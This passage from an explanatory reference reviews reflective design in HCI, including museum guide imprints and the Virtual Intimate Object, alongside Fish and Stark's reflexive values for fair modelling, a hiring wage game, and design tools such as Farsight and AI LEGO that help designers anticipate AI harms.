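Boehner and Sengers worked on handheld guides for art museums with Geri Gay, another HCI researcher. Designers usually wanted such guides to "optimise" a visit by giving people the right information at the right moment. This approach treats a museum as a place where experts inform novices. It leaves out much of what people experience there, such as walking through the rooms among strangers or being moved by a picture.

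In one of its earliest attempts, the team added a comment channel so that visitors could put their own words beside the curator's, but visitors hardly used it. When the researchers asked why, a common kind of answer was "I don't feel like what I have to say is of value." Like the staff and the designers, visitors had accepted that their role in the museum was to listen, whereas the team had assumed that they lacked a way to speak.

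The researchers therefore looked for something that visitors already did without permission. Everyone in a museum chooses which objects to stop at, and each choice is a kind of comment. In the new version, each visitor who borrowed a guide designed a small personal mark, or imprint. Whenever they selected an object to learn about, the guide left their imprint with it. Later visitors could ask who had made the object, how it was made, and "Who else visited this object?" One visitor found an object with a single earlier imprint and wondered whether its owner was "a kindred spirit".

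The team also tried vaguer displays, including a cloudscape that showed visitors' collective mood. *Imprints of Place*, a separate 2005 paper by Boehner and others on the imprint system, draws on interviews and usage logs. It reports that visitors responded positively despite some usability problems, and that they used the system to express themselves and to notice other people.

Sengers and colleagues argue that the older approaches would not have led them to these designs. Handheld guides already delivered information reasonably well, so Agre's approach would have had no impasse to work on, and visitors would probably not have asked for an experience they had never had. They concede that ludic design alone might have produced the same objects. Schön's account also explains more of the case than they acknowledge. The turning point was an ordinary surprise, when a feature failed and the designers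 asked why. They had created the situation in which it could fail when they built a rough version of their idea and put it in front of visitors.

### The Virtual Intimate Object

Kaye led the other project, which began from his own and his collaborators' experience of long-distance relationships. HCI researchers had designed for single users and for groups, but had no tradition of designing for couples. Designers also tended to assume that a communication device becomes more valuable as more people join. The team wondered what device they would build if only two people would ever use it, and whether it could convey intimacy with the least possible information.

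After interviewing couples and asking them to sketch devices, the researchers made the Virtual Intimate Object (VIO), a small circle in the Windows taskbar. When one partner clicked their circle, the other's turned bright red. The red faded quickly at first and then slowly, until the circle was transparent again after twelve hours. Another click restored it to full brightness. Each click carried one bit, the smallest unit of information, although the fading colour also showed roughly how long ago the partner had clicked.

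Five couples in long-distance relationships tried the VIO and filled in a logbook every day. They answered practical questions, such as what they would change, but also described what sound the object would make if it could, and drew their ideal version. They rated how intimate, embarrassing and enchanting the VIO was on a seven-point scale, then chose two more qualities and rated those. They also answered questions about the study itself, including what they would call the people running it. Their answers included "Mysterious Watchers" and "Intimacy Dream Team".

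The server logs showed that at least some of the couples clicked a great deal, and by that standard the project was a success. The logbooks showed what the clicking was like for them. One participant added the quality "driving us apart" and gave it 4 out of 7. A normal survey would treat a 4 as neutral, but the researchers took it as a polite way of being rude, since the participant had made the criticism by choosing that quality to rate. Participants also used the logbooks to ask for sounds and for different colours or icons.

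However, the couples wrote about the VIO in a logbook every day while using it, so the study can't separate the effect of the red circle from the effect of the writing. The researchers came to see the logbook as part of the experience and planned to study it separately. A bigger weakness is that it is hard to see what result would have counted against the design. When one participant accused the researchers of "creating computer dependency", they took the scepticism as a sign that they had encouraged reflection, so complaints could count in the design's favour as well as praise.

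### Six principles and six strategies

The four drew six principles from these projects and their sources, describing what reflective design is for, and six strategies for doing it. Some ask things mainly of designers, some concern what users should be able to do, and the rest involve both designers and users.

| | Principles | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers** | Find the limits of current design practice and change them; examine your own part in the process | Build technology as a probe; invert metaphors and cross boundaries between fields |
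| **Users** | Help users reflect on their lives; let them doubt and reinterpret the technology | Leave room for interpretation; give users licence to take part; show them what the system records about them |
| **Both** | Make reflection part of an activity, not a separate exercise; let designers and users learn from each other through the technology | Ask for feedback in ways that make users think |

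The first section of this reference used "reflexivity" to mean examining one's own part. Kaye's team took this to an extreme, since three of the paper's authors drew on their own relationships and had to ask how being users affected them as designers. People build a probe partly to learn from it, much as a social scientist runs an experiment. The comment channel became a probe by accident. It also taught the team that an unfamiliar feature needs some link to what people already do if they are to feel they have licence to take part.

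The principle about doubt applies most directly to AI. Sengers and colleagues write that when a technology monitors people, designers should avoid making it the final authority on what those people are doing. Users should be able to reject its account of them.

### How good the evidence is

Sengers and colleagues call both projects works in progress and describe them only briefly. The people who proposed the method also ran the projects and judged the results, and no other team tackled the same brief in a conventional way for comparison. A mistake would have done little harm to a museum visitor or a couple. The projects are decent evidence that designers can work this way and get unusual ideas from it, but they can't show that reflective designers make better products or would notice a serious harm.

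The paper acknowledges some of this. The strategies generate many possible designs but don't determine which is best, and inverting a metaphor rarely has one obvious result. Designers who invite people to use a system however they like also have no agreed standard for deciding that it has failed.

Ten years later Sengers returned to the problem of evaluation with Vera Khovanskaya and Eric Baumer. They looked back at three projects that at least one of them had worked on, and reported difficulties that the original publications had left out.

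- **Political language.** A tool displayed patterns in the wording of news and blogs, to help readers notice how writers frame an issue. People used it for at least eight weeks during the 2012 American election campaign. Many treated it as a bias detector for separating slanted reports from neutral ones, although the theory behind it holds that no report is free of framing.
- **Web browsing.** Another tool showed people their browsing data in deliberately odd and faulty ways, to make them question self-tracking. Some did, and some of the same people also imagined using it to improve their browsing habits.
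- **A farmers' market.** The researchers put up posters of provocative proposals, including ropes and poles that would rearrange themselves to direct the crowd, with no sign of who was responsible. Some visitors thought the market's management was planning these changes and complained. The management asked for a disclaimer and declined any follow-up.

In each case the researchers had withheld their purpose to avoid influencing the answers, a precaution HCI inherited from experimental psychology. Khovanskaya and colleagues call the result a double bind. If researchers explain what they hope people will reflect on, the explanation may cause any reflection that follows, but without it people lack the help they need to reflect in that way. For the political tool, they suggest openly explaining the idea of framing and then studying what people do with it. That seems sensible, though it means researchers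 can't show that the tool alone caused the change.

### What reviewers found, and the replies

By then many HCI researchers were designing for reflection, often without defining it. In *Revisiting Reflection in HCI*, Bentvelzen, Woźniak and colleagues (2022) examined 52 papers on systems meant to make users reflect. Eighteen gave no definition, and another 17 only referred to other people's. Six used Schön's, and one used the definition by Sengers and colleagues. Few of the studies tested whether anyone had reflected. One study, of an electronic assistant that asked reflective questions during prototyping, measured how much people liked the assistant, how stressed they were and how well they performed.

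The review also notes that reflection can do harm. Some people who track their own health or habits fall into rumination, a cycle of negative thoughts about themselves. In one study of fitness apps, multicoloured charts of unmet goals prompted significantly more rumination, while bar graphs offered better potential for reflection.

Some researchers have responded by trying to define reflection more precisely. Baumer (2015), in *Reflective Informatics*, drew on existing theories to propose three dimensions of reflection, including breakdown and inquiry. *Reflection Object as useful Concept when Designing for Reflection* (2019) found that existing systems were weakest at explicitly supporting transformation, the change that reflection is supposed to bring about. It offered designers sets of questions to use throughout a project.

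Bentvelzen and colleagues defend some of the looseness in how reflection is defined. They suspect that reflection inspires so many designs partly because it has many sides, and they would rather researchers state which definition they are using than agree on one. They also point to a new questionnaire that measures how well a system supports reflection. A loose definition works for inventing things, but a team that has to show it examined its assumptions needs a narrower one.

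The review covers only users' reflection, mostly on their health and daily lives. It gives little indication of whether the designers questioned themselves, which is the half of the 2005 proposal that matters more for reflexive design.

### People who never use the system

In both 2005 projects, the people affected by the technology were its users. A visitor who disliked the imprints could ignore them, and a couple could delete the circle. When recruiters use a system to rank job applicants, the applicants are affected but can't ignore or delete it.

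Some of the strategies would work badly in such a system. Leaving room for interpretation suits a red circle that a couple uses as a message, but a rejected applicant needs a clear reason and a way to dispute it. Playful provocation could be cruel in a letter refusing welfare. Hiding the purpose of a study, which annoyed people at a farmers' market, would be much worse for someone whose income depended on the answer.

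The methods aimed at designers transfer better. For example, the makers of the hospital risk score from the previous section equated medical need with future spending. Agre's second move would be to ask whom that assumption leaves at the margins, and one answer is sick people who cost little to treat. Inverting the assumption means starting from illness, and designers would then build a model like the one the auditors later trained to predict flare-ups. This is easy to see now, but designers working without hindsight would find many things at the margins, and the method gives them no way to tell which of these involves a serious harm.

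Asking people about their experience, as the study did with logbooks, is also worth copying. A company's records can show how often recruiters open the rankings, just as the server counted clicks, but not what it was like to be ranked. The company would have to ask the applicants, including those it turned down, and people who hope to apply again may not answer freely.

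## Four tests for a model that claims to be fair

Designers who look for what a model leaves out will find more than they can deal with. In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) try to make this search more manageable by proposing four "reflexive values" for people who build formal models: value fidelity, accuracy, value legibility and value contestation. These are standards for the modelling itself, and a team can use them whether it wants its model to promote fairness, privacy or something else.

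### Whether to model values at all

By 2021, computer scientists had written many mathematical definitions of fairness, and researchers disagreed about what to do with them. Some encouraged using them, some wanted modellers to stay out of certain areas altogether, and others ignored the question and kept improving speed and accuracy.

The case for modelling values is that people have to say exactly what they mean when they express it mathematically. Two managers who both want fair hiring may discover, when they write it down, that one wants equal selection rates and the other wants equal error rates. Fish and Stark also cite an argument by Rediet Abebe and colleagues that a model can show what is at stake in a decision, which gives people something definite to challenge.

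Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen object that modellers tend to consider only what they can express in the language of algorithms. They treat everything else as fixed, so someone modelling hiring takes the existing labour market as given. Adding a mathematical term for fairness doesn't solve this, because someone still decides what to leave out of the model.

Fish and Stark accept most of the criticism but would still allow people to model values under two conditions. The model must bear a reasonable relation to the value, and people must use it for a purpose that supports the value. If an employer used a precise measure of pay discrimination to work out how much it could get away with, the measure would meet only the first condition.

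### Five abstraction traps

Much of the criticism they were answering came from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer science students learn early to use abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as an employer or a court, so a modeller who ignores the institution can leave out what they want to measure. They describe five traps.

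Modellers fall into the *framing trap* when they include too little of the system in their model. Some American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score's developer might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparities will stay below a given level. But judges follow the score only some of the time, and if they override it more often for some defendants than for others, the guarantee no longer holds.

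People fall into the *portability trap* when they reuse a tool in a setting it wasn't made for. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers hadn't considered how villages might share a generator or pay for electricity. A hiring model may fail in a court for similar reasons. Selbst and colleagues think even moving a model from one court district to another can cause such a failure.

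Modellers fall into the *formalism trap* when they mistake a mathematical definition for the whole meaning of fairness. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but may legally fire the same person for another reason, so the outcome alone can't show whether the firing was wrong. Modellers also can't choose between conflicting definitions mathematically, because which errors matter most depends on the setting.

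The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that people change their behaviour when a technology arrives. When two otherwise identical hospitals got CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the results. A ranking model could similarly give a head office more power over its local recruiters.

Finally, the *solutionism trap* is assuming that the answer must be technology. Engineers who start from a tool and work outwards never reach the question of whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest checking for the traps in roughly the reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the traps into questions for developers, such as which changes in behaviour they intend and which unintended ones they can think of.

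Fish and Stark find these warnings useful but want more detailed guidance on the choices modellers make. They also doubt one remedy that Selbst and colleagues propose, which is to draw the boundary of the system wide enough to include at least some people or institutions. They argue that it is extremely hard to model how even two people interact, so a larger model isn't necessarily better.

### Values as hypotheses

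Another criticism concerns methods that try to build values into technology on purpose, including value sensitive design. *Values as hypotheses* (JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, 2015) objects to what it calls their "identify/apply" logic, in which designers first identify the right values and then apply them to the product, as if understanding a value and acting on it were separate jobs.

Suppose the company that ranks applicants for sales jobs chooses merit as its value. The first version of the model ranks everyone who recently took parental leave near the bottom. The team has to decide whether merit means last year's sales, sales per month worked, or something else, and they can't get the answer from their original decision to value merit. They learn what they meant by merit partly by trying to model it and looking at the results.

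Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, JafariNaimi and colleagues conclude that a value is a hypothesis until people confirm it through design. It helps them examine a situation and compare possible actions, but it isn't a formula for finding the right one. As an objection to value sensitive design, this is slightly unfair, because designers who use that method are supposed to repeat and combine its three kinds of investigation. Fish and Stark say that many such methods are already reflexive in practice.

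They accept the idea of values as hypotheses, but a hypothesis needs a better test than the modeller's own feeling that a design suits the value. The four reflexive values are supposed to provide one.

### The four values in a hiring model

Suppose the company's managers announce that their ranking will be fair, and the data scientists propose to guarantee this by selecting the same share of men and women.

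A model has *value fidelity* if its mechanism represents the value as people in that setting understand it. This test guards against calling a piece of mathematics "fair" and then using it anywhere. The team would ask applicants, recruiters and current sales staff what a fair chance at these jobs involves. If applicants mainly want the company to judge them on what they can do, equal selection rates capture little of this, because the company could achieve them by choosing the men carefully and the women at random. Fidelity is specific to a domain, so even if the model passes for sales jobs, the company should start the assessment again before using it for warehouse staff or selling it to a bank.

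Fish and Stark use *accuracy* to mean more than good predictions. The team should also check its proxies, such as the sales figures, and the structure of the model. If the model adds a fixed number of points for every year of experience, it rests on the assumption that a salesperson learns as much in the tenth year as in the first. This test guards against a model that predicts the wrong thing well. Fish and Stark add that a simple model that people have thought through will probably serve their values better than a complicated one.

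*Value legibility* requires modellers to deal with effects that people already know to be morally important, either in the model or in some other way. Otherwise the model leaves out a harm that is obvious to the people who suffer it. The company's ranking ends with a shortlist and contains nothing about pay, so the selection rates will stay equal even if recruiters then offer less money to people who have taken career breaks. The team could add pay offers to its data, or persuade the company to adopt one pay scale for everybody, which needs no model.

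*Value contestation* starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values, and that modellers take a side whenever they choose a definition. It guards against mistaking value judgements for data, for example when a dataset treats race as a fixed property of a person, or treats the crimes police recorded as the true amount of crime. The hiring team would show its definition of a good employee to the people it affects and expect objections. A saleswoman might say that the best territories go to men. A sales manager might insist that the company needs revenue to survive. Fish and Stark give no rule for settling such disputes and leave them to "old-fashioned political processes", which managers usually win in a company.

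### Before, during and after design

The method has three stages and begins before anyone writes code. Fish and Stark think that a single designer, or several with the same outlook, probably can't apply it properly. They want the people the system will affect most to represent their own interests, because designers may get those interests wrong. For the hiring model, this would mean inviting some applicants into the discussion, including people the company has turned down.

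The team then sets its goals. If it wants equality, it has to say equality of what. It should do this early because fairness is abstract enough for a team to call whatever the finished system does fair. Goals written down at the beginning give the team something to test the system against.

Perhaps the most important decision at this stage is whether to build the model at all. Modellers face a version of Collingridge's dilemma here, because they often can't know the consequences until they build. Fish and Stark recommend frank discussion within the team, and mention Katie Shilton's "values levers", moments in a project that open up a conversation about values. An obvious conflict between the goals and the available means is a strong sign that the project should stop. For example, the company may want to give people with unusual careers a chance, but have records only of past employees with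 conventional ones. A model trained on those records would be little help in assessing the people the company wants to find, and the recruiters would do better to interview some of them.

Less obvious cases are harder to decide. Fish and Stark admit that a team can't fully settle whether to deploy a system until it has tested one. By then the team has already built something, so deciding against the system means cancelling it.

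During design, the team turns a messy situation into variables, categories and relationships, which Fish and Stark call "reflexive discretization". For example, the hiring model could record a career break as a yes or no, as a number of months, or with a reason attached. A simple yes puts someone who was ill in the same category as someone who spent a year sailing. The team must also check that the model contains the information its values depend on, such as data on pay if one of those values is fair pay. Fish and Stark call this information a medium.

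After design, the team tests its assumptions as well as the model's predictions. It looks at how people respond, including whether they try to game the system, for example by copying phrases from the job advertisement into their résumés. Testing can also do harm, because companies often try out an unfinished system on some of their users, who may not have agreed to take part in an experiment. This stage has no fixed end, because job markets and applicants change, and a model that once suited its setting may no longer do so.

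### A model that treats everyone equally badly

Most mathematical definitions of fairness compare what different people or groups receive. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks this misses the purpose of equality. In *What is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she criticized a position she called luck egalitarianism. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), a reply to her, explains that luck egalitarians want to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. Anderson's alternative, often called relational equality, focuses on how people relate to one another, particularly whether some can dominate or look down on others.

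In *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, Fish and Stark (2022) quote Elizabeth Anderson's view that justice aims "to create a community in which people stand in relations of equality to others". They then use a simple game to show that a hiring model can pass the usual fairness tests and still fail to meet this aim.

A firm needs to fill a job and a candidate needs work. Each is at −1 until that happens. The firm offers a wage *w* between 0 and 3, which stands for pay and benefits together. If the candidate accepts, the payoffs are

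$$u_{\text{candidate}} = w-1 \qquad\qquad u_{\text{firm}} = 2-w$$

The two parties' gains from the hire always add up to 1. The candidate breaks even at a wage of 1, and a wage of 3/2 splits the gain equally. If the candidate refuses, both have to see what the rest of the market offers.

What happens depends on three beliefs. Let *F* be the wage that the firm thinks it would have to pay if this candidate refused. Let *C* be the wage that the firm thinks the candidate could get elsewhere, and *c* the wage that the candidate expects to get elsewhere. Suppose that

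$$F \ge C \ge c$$

Given its beliefs, the firm's best choice is then to offer exactly *C*. It expects the candidate to refuse anything less, which would leave the firm with 2 − *F*, no better than 2 − *C*. The candidate accepts because *C* − 1 is at least as good as the *c* − 1 they expect from refusing.

This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept from the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Each player does the best they can given what they believe, and nothing that happens proves them wrong. Their beliefs about what would have happened if they had acted differently can be completely wrong, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires those beliefs to be right too. Once the candidate accepts, neither side finds out what the market would have paid.

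Two different sets of beliefs therefore give two very different results for the same candidates, who are equally good at the job in both.

| | Low expectations | High expectations |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides think the candidate could get elsewhere | 0 | 3/2 |
| Firm's offer to every candidate | 0 | 3/2 |
| Candidate's payoff | −1 | 1/2 |
| Firm's payoff | 2 | 1/2 |
| Share of each group that gets the job | 100% | 100% |

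Fish and Stark call an equilibrium "blatantly unfair" to a player who gets zero or less from it, if both players get more than zero in another equilibrium. The low offer fits this definition because the equal split was also possible. Any offer up to 1 would fit it too.

But the low offer passes the standard tests. Equal selection rates, extended from yes-or-no decisions to offers of any size, become a condition called statistical parity:

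$$P(w \ge z \mid \text{group } a) = P(w \ge z) \quad \text{for every group } a \text{ and every amount } z$$

A firm that makes everyone the same offer always passes this test. When all candidates are equally productive, it also passes tests based on equal error rates and the rule that similar people should get similar treatment. The firm need not dislike anyone, and it isn't using group membership to guess who will work well. All these tests compare candidates with one another, so they don't measure the inequality between the candidates and the firm.

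A further result shows that the offers alone don't determine whether the outcome is unfair. Suppose the firm offers everyone 1/2, and the going rate elsewhere is 3/2. Candidates who know the going rate refuse, take a job elsewhere and end up with 1/2. Candidates who believe they have no alternative accept and end up with −1/2. An auditor who saw only the firm's offers couldn't tell these situations apart. This is a problem of value legibility, since the beliefs that cause the harm aren't in the data. The problem can also reinforce itself, because if every firm thinks that a certain kind of person has nowhere else to go, all of them will make low offers and the belief will become true.

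### How much the game proves

The proof is easy, as Fish and Stark say, because identical offers pass almost any test that compares people. It is still a useful criticism of New York's hiring law, under which a firm that underpaid everyone equally could publish a perfect impact ratio. Its connection to Anderson is less clear, because the definition of blatant unfairness depends only on payoffs. A rule that maximised the smaller of the two shares would force an equal split without any reference to social standing. Fish and Stark concede this, and expect the relational approach to matter more when people disagree about what each of them needs, which their game excludes by assumption.

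Oddly, the definition also makes a low offer blatantly unfair when the candidate really has no alternatives and the firm knows it. This is because there is another equilibrium in which the firm wrongly thinks the candidate has good prospects and pays accordingly. Fish and Stark don't want firms to deceive themselves, and they suggest that the remedy might be to change the market conditions that leave the candidate without alternatives.

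The test is harder to use when jobs are scarce. In the basic game the firm gains from every hire, so it can employ everyone, but the company in the running example has more applicants than jobs. Fish and Stark consider a firm with a limited number of jobs that offers each applicant either an equal split or nothing. If the applicants have no other options, the firm can give a job to one person only by taking it from another, and nothing counts as blatantly unfair under the test. They call this the "natural" setting for comparisons between groups, although they suspect that it is really an argument for policies that would change the setting. When applicants have options elsewhere, blatant unfairness becomes possible again. So an employer with ten vacancies and two hundred applicants would still have good reason to compare selection rates and error rates, and would also need to look at pay and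 applicants' alternatives.

### Whether reflexivity is worth anything by itself

In a 2000 article, *Against Reflexivity as an Academic Virtue and Source of Privileged Knowledge*, the sociologist of science Michael Lynch pointed out that scholars use the word "reflexivity" for many different things, and argued that being reflexive doesn't in itself give anyone better insight. People can examine their own assumptions badly, or examine them well and learn nothing of interest. For example, a development team could write a sincere statement about its members' similar backgrounds and then release the same model it would have released without the statement.

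Fish and Stark partly agree. They write that reflexivity "on its own is not a design panacea" and offer the four values as a way to channel it. This is a fair answer to Lynch for accuracy and legibility, because both direct the team to facts. The company can find out whether territories affect sales and whether its data include pay, and someone outside the team could check the answers.

Fidelity and contestation are less definite tests. A team cannot measure whether its model is faithful enough to what applicants mean by fairness, and it can listen to every objection and change nothing. Fish and Stark also describe the method as largely neutral between values. A company could use it to build a model that faithfully serves a value most applicants would reject, such as loyalty to management. Applicants are protected only if they take part in the process and have enough influence to object.

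There is little evidence that the method works. Fish and Stark developed it from their own attempts to model values, and in 2021 they called for pilot projects. Their hiring game later applied some of the ideas, using a theory of equality that the earlier paper had recommended to modellers and relying on the notion of value legibility. But the game is theoretical and involved no company or applicants, so it couldn't test the parts of the method that depend on getting different people to work together.

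Those parts may also be the hardest to find time for. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who worked on fair AI. The scientists engaged with social questions to some extent, but funding applications, staffing, the need for suitable data and models, and lack of time limited how far they could go. Most belonged to the same EU-funded project, so they may not be typical. But that project was meant to be interdisciplinary, and a commercial team with a launch date would probably have less freedom.

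### Models with no single domain

Value fidelity is hard to reconcile with general-purpose models. Fish and Stark want modellers to restrict each model to the social domain they designed it for, but a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can both rank job applicants and summarise medical notes. Taken literally, their restriction rules out general-purpose models.

The four values are more workable when applied to each use of the model. An employer that ranks applicants with a language model still chooses the instructions, the criteria, the cut-off and what recruiters do with the list. It can ask what fairness means for these jobs and let people dispute the criteria. Accuracy is harder to examine because the model's developer chose the training data and decided which kinds of answer to reward, and the employer usually can't inspect those decisions. The employer can submit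 the same résumé with and without a career break and compare the scores, but that is closer to an outside audit than to reflexive design.

The developer has the opposite problem, because it controls the training but can't foresee all the uses. Selbst and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the intended uses and limits of their code, and a developer could do the same for a language model or forbid some uses. Contestation hardly works at this level, because a general-purpose model may affect almost anyone, whereas a company could at least consult the people affected by a hiring model.

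Domínguez Hernández and Galanos (2023), in *A toolkit of dilemmas*, call the underlying tension the "scale dilemma". Companies save money by using the same data and models widely, but people in particular settings need ones that fit their circumstances. However, a dataset that fits only one situation defeats the purpose of modelling, and local projects can struggle to get funding and can place extra demands on the marginalised groups they are supposed to help. Domínguez Hernández and Galanos don't pick a side, and want developers to debate the choice for each project.

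Assessing each use separately also repeats a lot of work. If a hundred employers use the same language model to rank applicants, and it marks people down for career breaks, each employer has to discover this for itself unless they share results or the developer looks for the fault first.

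## Cards and software prompts used before anything is built

Fish and Stark want a team to set its goals and decide whether to build a model before anyone writes code. Teams may not know where to begin if they have never done this, or may skip it when they have a deadline. Researchers have therefore made tools that prompt designers and developers to consider these questions while an idea is still a sketch or a rough prototype. The toolmakers disagree about how much of this work a language model should do.

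### A kit for designers

Designers of AI products already have many ethics guides. Most are documents or websites that they have to stop work to read, and many assume the product already has a definite shape. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a kit for designers who have only a brief and some first ideas. The kit consists of a library, a set of cards and a map.

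The library describes eight things that AI can do: act, compare, detect, discover, estimate, forecast, generate and identify. Each entry has two example uses and some points to consider. Each of the 24 cards defines a value, lists questions about it and gives real examples. Fourteen cards are "enabled by design", meaning that the product should actively support the value, and ten are "safeguarded by design", meaning that it should protect people from harm. The map is a blank chart. Designers place a card along each axis and put their product ideas in the space between to see when an idea supports one value but undermines another.

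One brief in the study asked designers to help city residents feel that they belong to their neighbourhood. A designer might start with the library's entry on "discover", which covers systems that recommend content based on a person's past activity. That could lead to a feed that shows each resident the local news and events most likely to interest them. One participant designed such a feed and thought it respected people's preferences. While using the map, with cards on personalisation boundaries and cultural sensitivity, the participant began to wonder whether residents who each saw a different neighbourhood would be living together or separately. The revised design kept the personal feed but added a "commons", a second feed that is the same for everyone and isn't sorted by an algorithm.

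Quist found out what a layout would do by drawing it, and the map similarly gives designers something to react to. The map is also the kind of deliberate trigger that Sengers and colleagues recommended. But what designers learn from it depends on which cards they pick, and someone fond of an idea can choose two values that it already serves and learn nothing.

### What thirty designers thought of it

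The first version was a website with the library and the cards but no map. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues surveyed 30 designers who had worked on AI products. On average, the designers rated the kit's usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 and their likelihood of using it at 5.57. Twenty-six of them hesitated because they would have to leave the software they normally worked in. The researchers therefore moved the kit into FigJam, an online whiteboard where many designers already sketch and discuss ideas.

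Each card also had a slider for scoring a product idea from 1 to 7, and 21 of the designers questioned it. One asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. Teams settle such questions by talking, and the designers expected the sliders to start arguments about numbers. The researchers removed the sliders and a report that summarised the results, and they left the word "evaluate" out of the new instructions. These changes probably improve the conversations, but they also give a team less to check later, whereas Fish and Stark wanted goals definite enough to test a finished system against.

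The ratings are weak evidence of how well the kit works. The respondents watched two walkthrough videos but never used the kit, and they didn't see the map, which the researchers added afterwards. They didn't rate any other tool, so a score of 6.47 can't show that the kit is better than, for example, the Envisioning Cards, an older set based on value sensitive design. They were also experienced designers who already worked with AI, and less experienced designers might find the kit harder to use. The lower score for adoption is more informative because it came from people who liked the kit, but it only records what they predicted they would do.

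### Twelve designers try it

The researchers then watched 12 designers use the new version. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, with roughly half spent designing and most of the rest on an interview. The designers worked on either the neighbourhood brief or one about students' well-being.

One designer had sketched a study tool that would suggest a break whenever it detected stress. Placing the "autonomy" card next to "creativity support" made the designer uncomfortable, because the tool would take a choice away from students to help them, so the designer restructured the whole idea. Another wanted a "trustworthy" product and used the cards to list what that would require, including audit trails and user controls. Eleven of the 12 designers came up with specific features like these only after using the cards.

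The briefs also contributed to some of these ideas. The student brief specified a design centred on values such as autonomy, and the neighbourhood brief mentioned cultural sensitivity and trustworthiness. The designers of the feed, the study tool and the trustworthy product were therefore all working with a value already named in their brief. Designers given the same brief but no cards might have had some of the same thoughts, but the study had no such group.

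Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that designers who looked at the harm cards in the first ten minutes made more major revisions than those who looked later, an average of 3.26 compared with 1.84. They take this to support raising harms early. However, the researchers did not assign designers to look early or late, and those who looked early had more time to revise. The averages are also odd, because no whole number of revisions divided among 12 or fewer people gives 3.26 or 1.84. The researchers either counted in some other way or made a mistake.

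Everyone in both phases was a design professional. They imagined what residents and students might want, but no residents or students commented on the designs, which Fish and Stark would regard as a serious gap.

### Harms suggested beside the prompt

Many people now build AI applications without training a model. They write a prompt, plain-language instructions for a general-purpose language model, and check the output. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) began with sessions with ten people at Google who worked this way. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harm while writing prompts, but none of the six without it did.

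Farsight adds a warning symbol to the software people use to write prompts. Each time someone runs a prompt, Farsight turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a community-run collection of AI failures. The more reports resemble the prompt, the more urgent the symbol looks. Resemblance to past news is a rough proxy for risk, because a harm that no journalist has covered would not trigger a warning.

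Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with related headlines and uses of the application generated by a language model. These include intended uses, uses in high-stakes fields such as medicine, and misuses, each with a possible harm. A further click opens a tree that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people affected, then to the harms. Users can edit, delete and add branches. In the researchers' invented example, a teacher wants AI to comment on students' essays. One generated harm is that students may miss personal feedback. The teacher adds that checking the AI's comments might take longer than marking the essays, and she decides to stop building the application.

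To test Farsight, the researchers recruited 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers, and divided them into three groups of 14. Everyone first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. Each group then used a different tool to examine a program that detects toxic text. Finally, everyone listed the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help. One group used Farsight and another used Farsight Lite, which lacks the tree. The third used a document combining Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm with a published list of harm types.

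| Tool used between the two lists | Average change in harms found without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Document | −0.14 |

After using either version of Farsight, people found more harms on their own, at least for the next few minutes. Wang and colleagues write that the full version did better than Lite "across all measures", which doesn't fit these figures. But the full version had a stronger effect on how people thought. After using it, more of them considered people who never use the application and harms that lead to other harms.

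Both versions gave people ideas they might not have had alone. For example, the language model suggested that a personnel department might use the toxicity detector to screen job applicants. One participant then realised that the detector might wrongly reject people from under-represented groups and so damage the company's efforts to hire them.

A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them, and found no significant change in either. But agreement between the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

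The study also didn't track what participants later built. Some participants thought of remedies, such as letting people appeal when the detector removed their posts, and one would have reconsidered whether the feature was worth developing. Others found the experience upsetting because Farsight listed harms but offered no way to deal with them. The researchers later added links to safety resources.

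### A plan that colleagues can question

Farsight helps one person at a time, but companies usually build AI in teams. Developers know the technical plan, while designers and product managers often know more about the users. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds on Farsight's approach to help developers explain a plan early enough for their colleagues to object to it.

In AI LEGO, the developer describes the plan in blocks that represent eight stages, from formulating the problem to collecting feedback, and answers a question at each stage. A colleague then goes through the blocks with a checklist of questions, such as whether the problem itself is ethical and whether the chosen proxies suit the task. In the hiring example, the question about proxies would give a product manager a reason to ask about the sales figures before anyone had trained a model on them. The colleague can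 also describe someone the system might affect, such as a parent returning to work, and ask a language model how that person would react to the plan.

Wu and colleagues recruited 18 people and formed six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer who did not know one another. Each developer wrote three plans, which the product manager and designer reviewed in separate sessions. Each team used three tools in varying order: Google Docs with Microsoft's framework for anticipating harm, AI LEGO without the simulated people, and the full version of AI LEGO. The 12 reviewers found an average of 5.6 harms with the full version and 1.9 with Google Docs. Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool each had come from. They rated harms from the full version as more likely to occur, although the median was 3 out of 4 for both tools. They found no significant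 difference in severity.

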